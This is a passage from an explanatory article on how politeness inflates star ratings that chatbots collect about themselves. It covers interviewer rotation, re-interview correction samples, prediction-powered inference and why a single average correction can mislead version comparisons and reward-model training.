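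All the interviewers should work during the same period. Guven and colleagues point out that companies can update a model without announcing it, which could make the second half of a study differ from the first. To avoid this, they ran a small model on their own computers. They still had to revise their system after the first day, when it repeated questions and once produced long passages unrelated to the interview. Because they had randomised students within each day, they could compare only same-day interviews, and they reached the same conclusions.

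Rotation can't reveal an error that every interviewer shares, such as an extra half-star that all 20 draw from users. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend checking consistency by repeating questions in later sessions, varying the wording and randomising the order. These checks can expose ratings with no stable opinion behind them, but they also miss politeness that stays the same every time. The rotation should therefore include a plain form.

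### Correcting the rest with a small trusted sample

A company may want to keep its chatbot's questions, because they bring in more detail, and correct the ratings using a more neutral source. *Adjusting measurement bias in sequential mixed-mode surveys using re-interview data* (Klausch, Schouten and colleagues, 2015) proposes a version of this for ordinary surveys. Researchers repeat the important questions with some of the respondents, using the method they trust most, and adjust the main results to match.

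For example, 100,000 users give a chatbot an average of 4.20 stars when it asks. The company randomly chooses 1,000 of them to rate the same conversation again on a form from a research firm. These 1,000 people gave the chatbot 4.25 on average but give 3.90 on the form, so the estimated shift is 0.35. The correction subtracts it from the full average:

corrected average = 4.20 − (4.25 − 3.90) = 3.85

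The result is slightly below the form's average of 3.90 because the 1,000 people were, by chance, a little more generous to the chatbot than users in general, and the formula corrects for this.

The large sample also makes the result more precise. If ratings on the chatbot and the form each have a standard deviation of one star, and their correlation is 0.8, the margin of error falls from about 0.06 stars with the form alone to about 0.04, as it would with 2.5 times as many forms. If the correlation is 0.5, the gain disappears.

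None of this works if the 1,000 people answer only the form, because subtracting the gap between the two averages from the chatbot's average would give the form's average. The estimated shift would then be useful only for ratings the form didn't cover, such as last month's, and only if the shift had stayed the same.

Machine-learning researchers call the same formula prediction-powered inference, and usually use it to combine many cheap AI predictions with a few reliable human measurements. *PPI is the Difference Estimator* (Mozer, 2026) shows that the method is identical to a survey method from 1976. A newer version gives the predictions less weight when they predict the human measurements poorly, so they are less likely to make the estimate worse.

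The gains can be modest. *Using AI Predictions to Augment Rather Than Replace Surveys* (Wei and Zhu, 2026) tested the method on 83 questions from American surveys about opinions and health. When estimating averages, the best predictions helped as much as adding about 7% to 12% more respondents, and predictions by language models helped less. Those predictions were based on facts such as people's demographic background. A user's own rating from the day before should be a much better predictor, though the gain depends on how closely the two ratings agree.

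Someone who remembers giving four stars may want to seem consistent and repeat that rating when asked again, which would make the shift look too small. Asking half the sample on the form first would help detect this. The company also has to persuade most of the 1,000 people to answer, perhaps by paying them, because a response rate like the 16.7% in the Alexa study would leave a group that was no longer random.

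Trained human interviewers could question some of the sample and collect fuller explanations. They should not work for the company or describe the chatbot as their own, given what happened in Bangalore. The study by Guven and colleagues is a useful model because its human and AI interviewers used the same chat window and main questions. A form is probably the better standard for the star rating, since people may also want to please a human interviewer.

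### When subtracting the shift fails

A single correction fails when the chatbot shifts some groups' ratings more than others. Suppose a company compares an old version of its assistant with a warmer new one, using equal numbers of users:

| | Old version | New version | Apparent advantage of the new version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average when the assistant asks | 4.0 | 4.3 | +0.3 |
| Average on the form | 3.8 | 3.7 | −0.1 |
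| Shift | 0.2 | 0.6 | |
| After subtracting the average shift of 0.4 | 3.6 | 3.9 | +0.3 |
| After subtracting each version's own shift | 3.8 | 3.7 | −0.1 |

Subtracting 0.4 from both versions leaves the worse one ahead. Mozer proves that, in experiments, the error in the comparison equals the difference between the two groups' shifts, and that collecting more trusted answers doesn't reduce it. The company could therefore still choose the worse assistant, however many people fill in the form. It needs a separate correction for each version, which requires enough forms from each version's users.

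The same failure can occur between good and bad answers. In the earlier example of the review chatbot, private ratings of 4.5 and 2.5 became 4.6 and 3.1, an average shift of 0.35. Subtracting 0.35 from both ratings gives 4.25 and 2.75, which corrects the overall average but leaves a gap of 1.5 stars instead of 2.0. A manager could trust the corrected average, but a reward model trained on the corrected ratings would still score bad work too high.

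The overall correction also becomes wrong when the share of ratings for each product changes. It was right when half the ratings were for the worse product. If that share rises to 80%, the average shift becomes 0.5, and subtracting 0.35 still leaves the products looking better than they are.

A developer can't estimate a separate shift for bad answers without knowing which answers are bad. But it can compare the shift across kinds of task, or between conversations where the user corrected the chatbot and those where the user didn't. Survey statisticians would also put more of the trusted sample where the shift varies most. If the shift varies twice as much from person to person in emotional conversations as in coding, and the two are equally common, the developer should send twice as many forms about the emotional ones.

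Mozer also suggests testing a correction on a case where the right answer is known. A company could give two groups of users the same assistant, question both groups in the same way, and apply its correction as if they had used different versions. A clear difference between the groups' corrected results would mean something was wrong with the method.

Training data need a more elaborate correction because each comparison influences the model. *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (2026) describes a method for training directly on preferences. It uses pairs of answers judged by people to correct the training signal from a larger set judged by AI, even when the two sets contain different kinds of answers. A developer could try using a small set of choices from a neutral form to correct a larger set that a chatbot collected about itself. But the method was designed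 to correct AI judges' mistakes, and nobody appears to have tested it on bias caused by people's politeness.
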